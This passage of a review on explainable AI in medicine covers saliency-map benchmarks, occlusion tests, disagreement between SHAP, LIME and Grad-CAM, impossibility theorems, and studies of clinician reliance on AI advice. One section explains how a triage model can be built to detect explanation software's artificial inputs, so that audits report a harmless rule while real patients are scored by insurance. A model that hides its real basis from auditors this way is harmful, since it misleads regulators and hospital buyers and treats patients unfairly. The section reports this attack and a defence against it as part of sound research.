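Another approach is to check whether a heat map marks where a radiologist sees the disease. Stanford researchers published a benchmark for this, CheXlocalize, in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three others outlined them independently, to show how well experts do at the task. The researchers then compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with the first pair's outlines. They measured overlap and counted hits, cases in which the map's hottest point lay inside the outline.

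All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The best combination, Grad-CAM on a network of CheXNet's design, was on average 24% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hits. The largest gap was for lung lesions, at 76% on overlap. The maps generally did worst on small or irregular findings, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributes to this. However, Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on overlap for consolidation and for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

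Chapagai and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026 with their own models on 520 of the benchmark's findings. Grad-CAM's maps scored a hit for 57.5% of them with the convolutional network but 38.1% with the transformer, a newer type of network. The radiologists scored 88.8%.

A low score can result from a flawed heat map or from the model relying on the wrong part of the image. In the 2022 benchmark, the network was excellent at recognising support devices such as pacemakers and chest tubes, but the hottest point of its map landed on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have used the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or it may have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of patients with devices. In the second case, the benchmark penalises the heat map for working as designed. The benchmark paper acknowledges that its results cannot separate these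 explanations.

High scores are also ambiguous. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs, at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart takes up much of the middle of the image, so a map could easily hit it without reflecting what the network used.

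### Hiding parts of the image

Researchers can separate the heat map's errors from the model's by hiding part of the image and running the model again. If the region the map highlights matters to the model, hiding it should change the answer more than hiding a region the map doesn't highlight.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied medical vision-language models, which take an X-ray and a written question and reply in words. The usual heat map for such a model shows its attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different parts of the image and the text. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid, hid one square at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. For MedGemma-4B, they used a 16 by 16 grid, which required 256 runs per image.

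The correlation between a square's attention and its effect on the answer was −0.10 for the standard version of MedGemma, and between −0.05 and −0.17 for versions with extra training. On a second collection of X-rays, it was about 0.06. These correlations are all so weak that the maps are better described as unrelated to the influential regions than as reversed.

In the same experiment, the heat map for the standard MedGemma understated how much the model relied on the findings. The boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings accounted for 14.8% of the effect of hiding squares, but only 8.7% of the attention. The map for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, overstated this reliance, with 19.8% of the attention inside the boxes but only 3.1% of the effect. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time with no image at all, so a heat map over the X-ray could explain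 little about its answers.

As a check on their method, Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two conventional chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM, and report that these passed. The contrast with the vision-language models is less sharp than they suggest. One classifier's map scored a hit in 37.5% of cases, significantly better than chance but below the 44 to 51% of the best MedGemma maps. When the researchers restored the image piece by piece, starting with the hottest parts of the map, the classifier's average confidence was 0.690, compared with 0.666 when the order was random. That difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but no larger than the biggest difference they saw among the vision-language models.

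Hiding part of an image with a patch can itself change the model's answer. To measure how much this matters, Poolpol and colleagues trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They then compared seven saliency methods by removing patches from the scans, starting with those each method ranked most important. Each method's score was the model's average confidence as patches were removed, so lower was better. When black squares replaced the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and removal in random order scored 0.355, so Grad-CAM seemed almost worthless. When the transformer skipped the removed patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512.

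The order of the leading methods also changed with the type of filling, although the two best were always close. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four versions of the test. It provably marks the locations that certain convolutional networks use, but the proof does not extend to transformers. Poolpol and colleagues used a single model that was right only 57% of the time, so their ranking may not hold for more accurate models. Their warning about black squares still applies to many earlier experiments. Sadanandan and Behzadan filled their squares with grey and report that no other filling made the correlation positive.

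### Disagreement between methods

A hospital that applies two explanation methods to the same prediction may get two different explanations. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they had come across such disagreements in their daily work. The interviews don't measure how often any two methods conflict.

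More recently, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each explanation was concentrated on the chest rather than the background, shoulders or neck, then checked whether different methods ranked the X-rays similarly on this measure. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed poorly with both (0.06 to 0.45). With the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately and Grad-CAM was the outlier. A hospital therefore cannot resolve the disagreement permanently by discarding the outlier, because a different method may be the outlier for another model.

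Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the 80-year-old with high lactate in the combination model, SHAP attributes 0.30 of the risk to lactate, while a counterfactual explanation shows that normal lactate would lower the risk by 0.60. The disagreement becomes harmful when software labels both numbers the "importance" of lactate. A clinician then has no way to choose between them and may prefer the one that fits the diagnosis she already suspected.

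*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Agreement alone would not make the explanations accurate, since two methods can share a fault. But most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, so if the training also makes the model closer to linear around each patient, the explanations should become more accurate.

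### Models built to deceive their explanations

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered patients, many of whom could not exist. A dishonest developer can take advantage of this, as Slack and colleagues described in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Suppose a company wants its triage model to favour privately insured patients without anyone finding out. It builds three components:

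1. a rule that scores patients by their insurance;
2. a harmless rule that scores them by their blood pressure;
3. a detector that distinguishes real patient records from the artificial ones that explanation software generates.

The model applies the insurance rule when the detector identifies a real record, and the blood pressure rule otherwise. It therefore scores every real patient by insurance. But the explanation software mostly tests the model on artificial records, so it reports that blood pressure drives the scores.

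The remedy that Cinà and colleagues relay is to keep unrealistic records out of SHAP's calculations. This removes the difference the detector depends on, provided the software can generate realistic patient records, which is hard when records contain many related values. But the remedy can also make explanations of an honest developer's model less accurate, because SHAP can then credit an input that the model never uses, as in the earlier example of blood pressure and lactate.

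The attack matters most to regulators and hospital buyers, who might otherwise accept an explanation as proof that a product is fair. It provides little evidence of how often explanations of honestly built models mislead doctors.

### What the impossibility theorems assume and rule out

Nobody has to cheat for an attribution to be uninformative. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, concerns questions such as whether raising a patient's lactate would raise the predicted risk. The proof is easiest to follow for a model with a single input. Because SHAP's contributions must add up to the whole difference from the reference average, the single input receives all of it:

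$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose the patient's lactate is 4, the predicted risk is 0.50 and the reference average is 0.30, so the attribution is 0.20. In one model, risk rises as lactate passes 4, while in another it falls. Both can predict 0.50 at 4, and both can be adjusted far from 4, where some of the reference patients are, until their averages are 0.30. They then get the same attribution, although the right answer to the clinician's question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

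The general theorem covers any rule for answering such a question from the attribution alone. Its sensitivity is the share of "yes" cases it recognises, and its specificity the share of "no" cases, each calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule with 90% sensitivity therefore cannot guarantee a specificity above 10%, which is no better than answering "yes" at random nine times out of ten.

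The result depends on several assumptions. The attribution method must have the two properties described earlier, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, and the input must vary continuously. Some of the reference data must lie outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and quite differently elsewhere. Linear models don't meet this condition, and attributions describe them correctly. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because its values do not add up in the required way. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which reliably shows the effect of very small changes.

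A worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter but less than half of the time. The experiments in which they found SHAP close to guessing used ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of them medical. On images, LIME and the gradient methods were also close to guessing, but the researchers had asked about individual pixels. Radiologists ask about regions, so this finding applies only loosely to heat maps.

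The theorem does not rule out learning how a model behaves by running it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input. With $n$ random trials, the test raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

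$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

For an output change of 1%, an input change of 5% and $L=1$, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If ten inputs are varied together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90% sensitivity. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach is impractical for a whole X-ray.

### Which failures can be managed

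Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation methods can be unfaithful, sensitive to noise and open to attack. They reply that every technology can fail, and that people can still use it if they know how it fails and how to counter those failures. They also point to the uncertainty estimates mentioned earlier, and advise using a simple transparent model whenever possible.

Uncertainty estimates deal well with random error. LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so software can repeat the calculation to see how much the result varies. It can then report that lactate's contribution is 0.30, give or take 0.02, or withhold a chart that changes too much between runs. It could also test robustness by altering an image slightly and checking whether the explanation map changes while the prediction stays the same.

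But these estimates do not help when an explanation is calculated precisely but does not provide the information the clinician needs. In the lactate example, both models have an attribution of exactly 0.20, with no uncertainty, and the clinician still cannot tell whether the risk rises or falls. More samples would not resolve the disagreement between SHAP and a counterfactual explanation either. In those cases the remedy is to run the model with the input changed, or to tell the clinician plainly what the number means.

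Heat maps are harder to manage because no one knows what the correct map would be, a barrier that Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital could try a rough check, treating a finding as doubtful if its map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automated version of this check on 25,554 X-rays from Stanford, the two hospitals in Hanoi, and the hospital whose images had trained their models. Between 47% and 66% of the models' findings were false alarms, depending on the model and the site. The researchers checked whether explanations of correct findings were more concentrated on the chest than those of false alarms.

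For the convolutional network, the correct finding had a more concentrated heat map than the incorrect one in 48% of comparisons at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi (chance is 50%). The correct finding had the higher model confidence more often, in 65%, 61% and 69% of comparisons respectively. Adding the heat maps to an error detector based on confidence and tuned at the training hospital never meaningfully improved it, and in Hanoi made it worse. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings in Hanoi reduced false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced them to 50%.

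This is probably because a confident false alarm also comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as plausible as that of a correct finding. But measuring how concentrated a map is on the chest is crude, because it can't detect when the map marks the wrong lung. A radiologist would notice that error at once, but no radiologists took part in the experiment.

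## Whether an approximate explanation can give understanding

How closely an explanation matches the model does not by itself determine whether a clinician learns anything true from it. In 2021, critics gave two separate arguments that post-hoc explanations don't provide understanding. Babic and colleagues based theirs on the mismatch between the explanation and the model, and Ghassemi and colleagues based theirs on what people do with explanations.

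### Ersatz understanding

The argument of Babic and colleagues has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, so the reasons it gives are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions", and may have no causal connection to them.
2. Understanding a prediction means knowing the actual reasons for it.
3. The explanation looks like a list of reasons, so people who read it believe they understand.

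They conclude that readers are likely to end up with ersatz understanding.

Babic and colleagues claim that post-hoc rationales are unlikely to improve anyone's understanding of a model's "inner workings". Their argument needs the broader premise that understanding requires the actual reasons, though they never state it outright. But most drivers know little about a car's inner workings and can still predict quite well what it will do when they brake on a wet road.

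The argument also moves from the claim that an explanation does "not necessarily" give the model's reasons to the claim that it "likely" misses them. How often an explanation misses them depends on the method and the model, and the results of the experiments in the previous section varied widely between methods. Babic and colleagues' partial answer is that people can check the quality of an interpretable model's explanations in advance, but nobody can do this for every explanation that a post-hoc method will generate.

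Whether readers come away with a false impression is a question about psychology. Babic and colleagues mention narrative fallacies, in which people rework explanations into misleading stories, and point to the many medical practices that doctors followed for years before discovering that they did not work. In *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*, Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023) relay more direct evidence that even data scientists sometimes relied too heavily on interpretability tools and struggled to describe the resulting charts accurately. A clinician with a few minutes between patients is unlikely to do better. But Nasarian and colleagues also report that too much information about a simple, readable model can overwhelm users and make them worse at noticing its serious errors. Interpretable models can evidently leave false impressions too, although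 their users can still check the actual calculation.

### The interpretability gap

Ghassemi and colleagues describe a problem that would remain even if a heat map matched the model perfectly:

1. A heat map shows where in the image the model found something important, but not what it found there.
2. The clinician has to fill in the rest herself.
3. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used.

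A clinician looking at one patient's heat map will tend to assume the model's output had a sound basis, whether or not it did.

If a red patch covers the lower left lung, the network may have responded to consolidation, the outline of the heart, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. The patch would look the same in each case. A radiologist who has already noticed the consolidation will probably take the patch as a sign that the network responded to it too. Nasarian and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for existing beliefs.

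Some radiologists read heat maps this way. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one said that the heat map boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw", although it showed him only where the software had found something. Others noticed this limit and asked for software that would also explain why it had reached its conclusion. One suggestion was to distinguish between types of lesion, such as a calcified nodule and a soft-tissue mass.

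Researchers who develop explanation methods accept much of this. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) acknowledges that human interpretation of heat maps "can be difficult and erroneous".

The premise about confirmation bias has limits, however. If a heat map's red patch lies over the patient's shoulder, even a radiologist who agrees with the diagnosis should wonder how the network reached it. Heat maps are most misleading when valid and invalid evidence for the diagnosis overlap in the image, as when a chest tube crosses the diseased part of a lung, because the map doesn't show which one the network used.

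A guess about what a heat map means is harder to check for a single patient than for a large collection of images. A data team can gather a thousand heat maps, guess that the network is responding to chest tubes, and compare X-rays with and without them. A clinician has only one image and nothing to compare it with. According to Cinà and colleagues, this is why Ghassemi and colleagues object to explanations for individual decisions, because the user too often can rely only on an unwarranted intuition.

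### Maps, idealisations and plain mistakes

Philosophers have mainly attacked the premise that understanding a decision requires knowing the actual reasons for it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees with the critics that nobody can explain a black box's individual decisions in the sense used in the philosophy of science, which requires an explanation to be true. But he thinks understanding is less demanding. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better by changing the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, though it still has to include the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can also understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false.

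Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, argues that LIME works in much the same way as idealisations in science, except that it is a model of another model. Idealisations are deliberate misrepresentations that make something easier to grasp, and philosophers who study understanding broadly agree that people can learn a great deal from them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a similar point against Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, arguing that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

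This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a false explanation can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular false explanation does. Páez himself discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down, because his belief names the wrong cause rather than simplifying the real one.

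A post-hoc explanation can be false because it leaves out minor details or because it names the wrong inputs. A LIME chart that omits twenty inputs with tiny effects is still roughly right about the model. A SHAP chart that credits blood pressure, when the model uses only a correlated input, is wrong about what the prediction depends on. A clinician can't tell from the charts which kind of error she is looking at.

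Páez therefore attaches conditions. Users must know where a surrogate model is reliable and where it isn't. The surrogate should match the original model as closely as possible and be understandable to its intended users. Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez but don't discuss these conditions. They sensibly recommend telling clinicians about an AI system's known weaknesses, but clinicians also need to know the weaknesses of the explanation.

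Subway passengers easily meet the conditions. The map's distortions are the same every day, and people soon learn not to use it to estimate walking distances. LIME's errors change from patient to patient, so a clinician who discovers where one explanation goes wrong has learned little about the next. The measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing with each explanation would be the nearest equivalent to knowing the map's distortions. The clinician would also need time to take in the explanation. Páez observes that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with an experiment on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

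These idealisations may also omit what makes a complex model useful. The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that SHAP works for simple additive models, but that when a model has many interactions, each SHAP value averages over so many combinations that it may no longer mean anything useful. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, warn that a simple explanation may hide the patterns that justified using a complex model. A subway map can omit the streets because trains don't run on them, but the interactions an explanation omits may be the reason the hospital bought the black box.

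This objection is serious but not decisive, because a model that is complicated overall may behave simply among patients similar to the one whose prediction is being explained. LIME depends on the model behaving this way, and someone still has to check whether it does for that patient.

Sullivan ends up closer to the critics than her defence of idealisation might suggest. She found that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations were subject to "idealization failure", and she proposed remedies. Her work supports developers' efforts to build better explanations but gives clinicians little reason to rely on the current ones.

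### Functional understanding

Hatherley and colleagues place more weight on functional understanding. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a model's output changes with its input has some causal understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its parameters. She can therefore better judge how much to rely on its output, and explain to patients how she used it.

This is compatible with most of what Babic and colleagues say, since letting users vary the inputs, as they suggest, is about the most direct way to acquire functional understanding. The remaining disagreement is over whether a chart or heat map also teaches people to predict the model's outputs.

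Hatherley and colleagues cite *Are Explanations Helpful?* by Wang and Yin (2021) as evidence that an approximate explanation can give understanding. The study found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's outputs would respond to changed inputs, but its full results were more mixed. Wang and Yin compared four types of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend and predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land, because the people they recruited online would know more about the first subject than the second. They tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and adjust their trust accordingly. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, charts of each input's contribution, similar to SHAP charts, achieved more of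 them.

If the benefit of explanations depends on expertise, they could be more useful in medicine, since doctors know their subject better than online recruits know criminal justice. But doctors also use AI where their own expertise is limited. An emergency doctor reading a chest X-ray at night without a radiologist may be closer to the recruits in the forest task. Neither the criminal justice task nor the forest task was medical or involved images.

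*HIVE* (2021) showed participants four explanations of the same bird photograph, each for a different species, and asked them to identify the one for the species the model had chosen. When the model was right, people using Grad-CAM succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With three image models designed to provide explanations as part of their calculation, the success rates were 33.8%, 45.6% and 54.5%. Grad-CAM's maps therefore carried information about the model, and building explanations into a model did not guarantee that people could use them.

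Participants in *HIVE* struggled to use heat maps to work out which species the model had predicted, and they did worse when the prediction was wrong. The paper suggests that people may favour heat maps centred on the object, which is a poor guide to what the model predicted. If radiologists do the same, they will find it easiest to work out the model's prediction when it matches their own and hardest when it is wrong.

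Hatherley and colleagues cite Páez in support, but he thinks functional understanding falls short. In his view, people who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs can form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". To answer "what if" questions properly, they need to know something about how the model works. He compares people without this knowledge to someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet but couldn't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. He prefers surrogates that represent the model's overall structure. These are also post-hoc explanations, so he still supports the defence of such explanations, but not its appeal to functional understanding.

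He is right that a few trials do not justify generalising. In the earlier lactate example, what a clinician learns by rerunning the model for a patient over 75 would not hold for a younger one. But the extra run is enough for that patient, and the clinician can use it without a theory of the model.

She does gain functional understanding this way, but she gets it from the model itself, without an explanation. An explanation could still help her decide which inputs to change. With two inputs she can try everything, but some hospital models use more than fifty, measured at many times. A chart that helped her choose three values to test would be useful even if she couldn't trust the numbers on it.

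### Asking clinicians whether they understand

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people whether they have it. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two academic health systems. The survey showed them five synthetic patients, based on real records, whom a neural network had rated at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. The counterfactual replaced a few of the patient's measurements with another patient's so that the predicted risk fell below the top 5%. The rule listed conditions sufficient to keep the predicted risk in the top 5%, almost regardless of the other measurements.

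Participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2. Attributions averaged 0.74 on whether the explanation had increased participants' understanding of how the model makes predictions, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for trust in the prediction and for how well participants understood the explanation itself. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers use attributions as the main type of explanation and the others as supplements.

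These self-reported ratings cannot distinguish real from ersatz understanding, because a person with ersatz understanding believes that she understands and will give the same rating as someone who does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures.

Some of their results call for particular caution. Participants who trusted clinical AI more at the outset also reported understanding the explanations better, by 0.34 points for each extra point of trust, though this result was only just statistically significant. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to them, and they may not reveal whether raising a measurement would raise the predicted risk. Participants rated counterfactuals lower than the attributions, even though a counterfactual states directly what the model would output for certain changed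 values.

The attribution scores were also hard to interpret. In one example, the patient's oxygen supply scored 4.5, meaning that it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did. Many readers would probably conclude only that oxygen was important, which is true but does not tell them how the prediction would change if the patient needed less oxygen.

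None of this proves that the clinicians were mistaken about their understanding. Researchers could test this by describing the same patient to them with a normal breathing rate, asking whether the model would still report a high risk, and comparing their answers with those of clinicians who had seen no explanation. Clinicians with functional understanding should predict the model's output better than this comparison group, while those with ersatz understanding would be more confident but no more accurate.

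The choice of test affects what developers build. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable and stories that people find helpful but have little to do with what the model did. Developers guided only by ratings have an incentive to choose the stories. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, notes that researchers have not agreed on a common way to evaluate explanations.

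### Inputs that already have a meaning

Cinà and colleagues reply that the interpretability gap mostly affects images. When a heat map marks the area of a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney. But if an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out glucose and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. She may also distrust a prediction because the model treated a laboratory result as harmless and she finds it worrying.

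This narrows the gap, but a clinician can't tell from the name of an input how the model used it. Suppose an explanation gives a high score to a lactate measurement taken 20 hours after admission. The model may have responded to the level itself, to a rise since the previous test, or even to the fact that the test was done at all, since doctors tend to order one when they are already worried. A clinician will probably assume that the level mattered, just as the radiologist assumed that the network had seen consolidation.

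Developers can also narrow the gap for images by changing the model. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, notes that heat maps show where a model looked, "not why it decided". It describes an advantage of systems that first outline the bone and then measure how much has been lost. A dentist would take the same measurement, so she can check the outline and correct it. The neural network that draws the outline may still be a black box, but she can follow the step from outline to diagnosis.

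### Describing a model and explaining a disease

A clinician who knows exactly how a model uses each input may still draw the wrong conclusion about her patient. Most medical AI learns which measurements tend to accompany a disease, whether or not they cause it, so an accurate explanation of the model describes those associations.

Carriero and colleagues demonstrated the difference with simulated patients, having chosen in advance what caused their kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. The model performed well. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80% of the time. They then applied SHAP to the model.

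| Input | Role in the simulation | What SHAP showed | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Least important input | The model already knew who had hypertension |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients had lower predicted risk | All the patients were in hospital, where older people are often admitted for other reasons |
| Insulin | No effect on kidney disease | Most important input | Diabetes leads to both insulin treatment and kidney disease, and the model had no record of diabetes |

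SHAP described the model correctly in every row. A doctor who mistook these descriptions for an account of the disease might tell a patient that smoking hardly matters to the kidneys, or take a patient with diabetes off insulin. A counterfactual explanation would be no safer, because "Without insulin, the predicted risk would have been lower" could be true of this model.

Cinà and colleagues accept that an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model does. But the simulation is also a problem for their suggestion that clinicians check whether a model's reasons are sensible. A clinician who learned that the model assigns lower risk to older patients would probably think it was broken, even though it had correctly learned a pattern among hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations can be a poor basis for judging whether a model is plausible. A surprising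 explanation is still worth reporting to the people who maintain the model, as long as nobody treats it as proof of a fault.

This problem affects interpretable models just as much, so it is not a reason to prefer them. Carriero and colleagues point out that people make the same mistake with ordinary regressions when they read every coefficient as a causal effect.

How much the approximation matters depends on the decision. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, observe that philosophers often expect medical explanations to identify causes, because doctors want to know where to intervene. They suggest that an attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying a treatment takes more. A nurse deciding which patient to check first mainly needs an accurate prediction, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know what is making the patient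 ill. If a model has learned only associations, even a flawless explanation of it will not identify that cause.

In practice, clinicians may not separate what they learn about the model from what they believe about the patient. Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five measurements that best indicated each patient was in danger, and let them revise the ranking after every explanation. Participants revised their view of the patient after learning about the model, changing an average of 0.81 positions after seeing an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual.

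Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can improve decisions by offering a second opinion. That is possible, since the model learned from 284,302 hospital admissions and may well have picked up warning signs that clinicians overlook. But the patients were synthetic, with some measurements altered at random to make them look sicker, so there were no real outcomes to show whether the new rankings were better.

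## Whether explanations help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need cases with known answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They can count how often clinicians follow the right advice and overrule the wrong advice, with and without explanations. Many studies instead ask clinicians how much they trust the AI, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

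### Trust and appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude towards a model, and reliance as the model's influence on what a person does. A radiologist may trust a program in general but overrule it on a particular scan, or distrust it but go along with it at the end of a long shift.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. In five studies, explanations increased clinicians’ trust in the AI, and in three they made no significant difference. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

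Explanations can change clinicians' trust in an AI without changing their behaviour. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 radiologists to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans each, first alone and then with AI recommendations. For half of the radiologists, the program also listed each nodule's characteristics, such as its size and margins, as the basis for its estimate of malignancy. (Two expert radiologists had written these lists.) Trust fell significantly in this group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of their assessments they changed after seeing the AI's recommendations.

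An explanation can also win trust without having any content. A placebic explanation looks like a reason but offers no insight, for example "the risk is high because the model rated this patient's data as high-risk". Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which placebic and real explanations led to similar levels of reported trust. A high trust score is therefore poor evidence that clinicians have learned anything from an explanation.

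### A formula for the accuracy of clinician and AI together

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a lesion, the accuracy of a clinician working with an AI is

$$\text{team accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $p$ is the share of its right advice that the clinician follows, and $q$ is the share of its wrong advice that she overrules. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and she follows 90% of its right advice and overrules half of its wrong advice. Together they are right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases. If there are more than two possible answers, the formula is too generous, because a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

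An explanation can raise team accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. Suppose it makes clinicians follow all advice, right or wrong, five percentage points more often. Then $p$ rises by 5 points and $q$ falls by 5. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. Following both right and wrong advice more often by the same amount improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

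In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use an existing name for this, the blind-adherence paradox, and report a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment. They asked 240 members of the public to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they overruled (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The formula gives an accuracy gain of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which matches the improvement they measured.

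Researchers therefore need to report $p$ and $q$ separately. They can also compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between these rates is zero for someone who follows advice at random, and it should widen if an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong. In the car experiment, it widened only from 9.9 to 12.3 points.

The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

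### Heat maps for radiologists and factory workers

Hatherley and colleagues base their claim that explanations can make clinicians more accurate mainly on one article, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). In it, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues report two preregistered, randomised experiments. In the medical experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one lesion. Every radiologist saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each X-ray, with scores below 90 indicating a suspected lesion, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with the same kinds of help.

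The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty or diseased cases that people classify correctly and the share of normal cases that they classify correctly. This prevents the many normal cases from dominating the result.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
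| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) is good evidence that heat maps can help, because the participants were specialists, the X-rays were real, and the two groups differed only in whether they saw heat maps. But the article's discussion states, about both experiments together, that experts with heat maps were "more likely to overrule" the AI's predictions "when they were wrong". Hatherley and colleagues quote this sentence as evidence that heat maps help users distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. The sentence is true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled wrong advice less often when they had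 heat maps.

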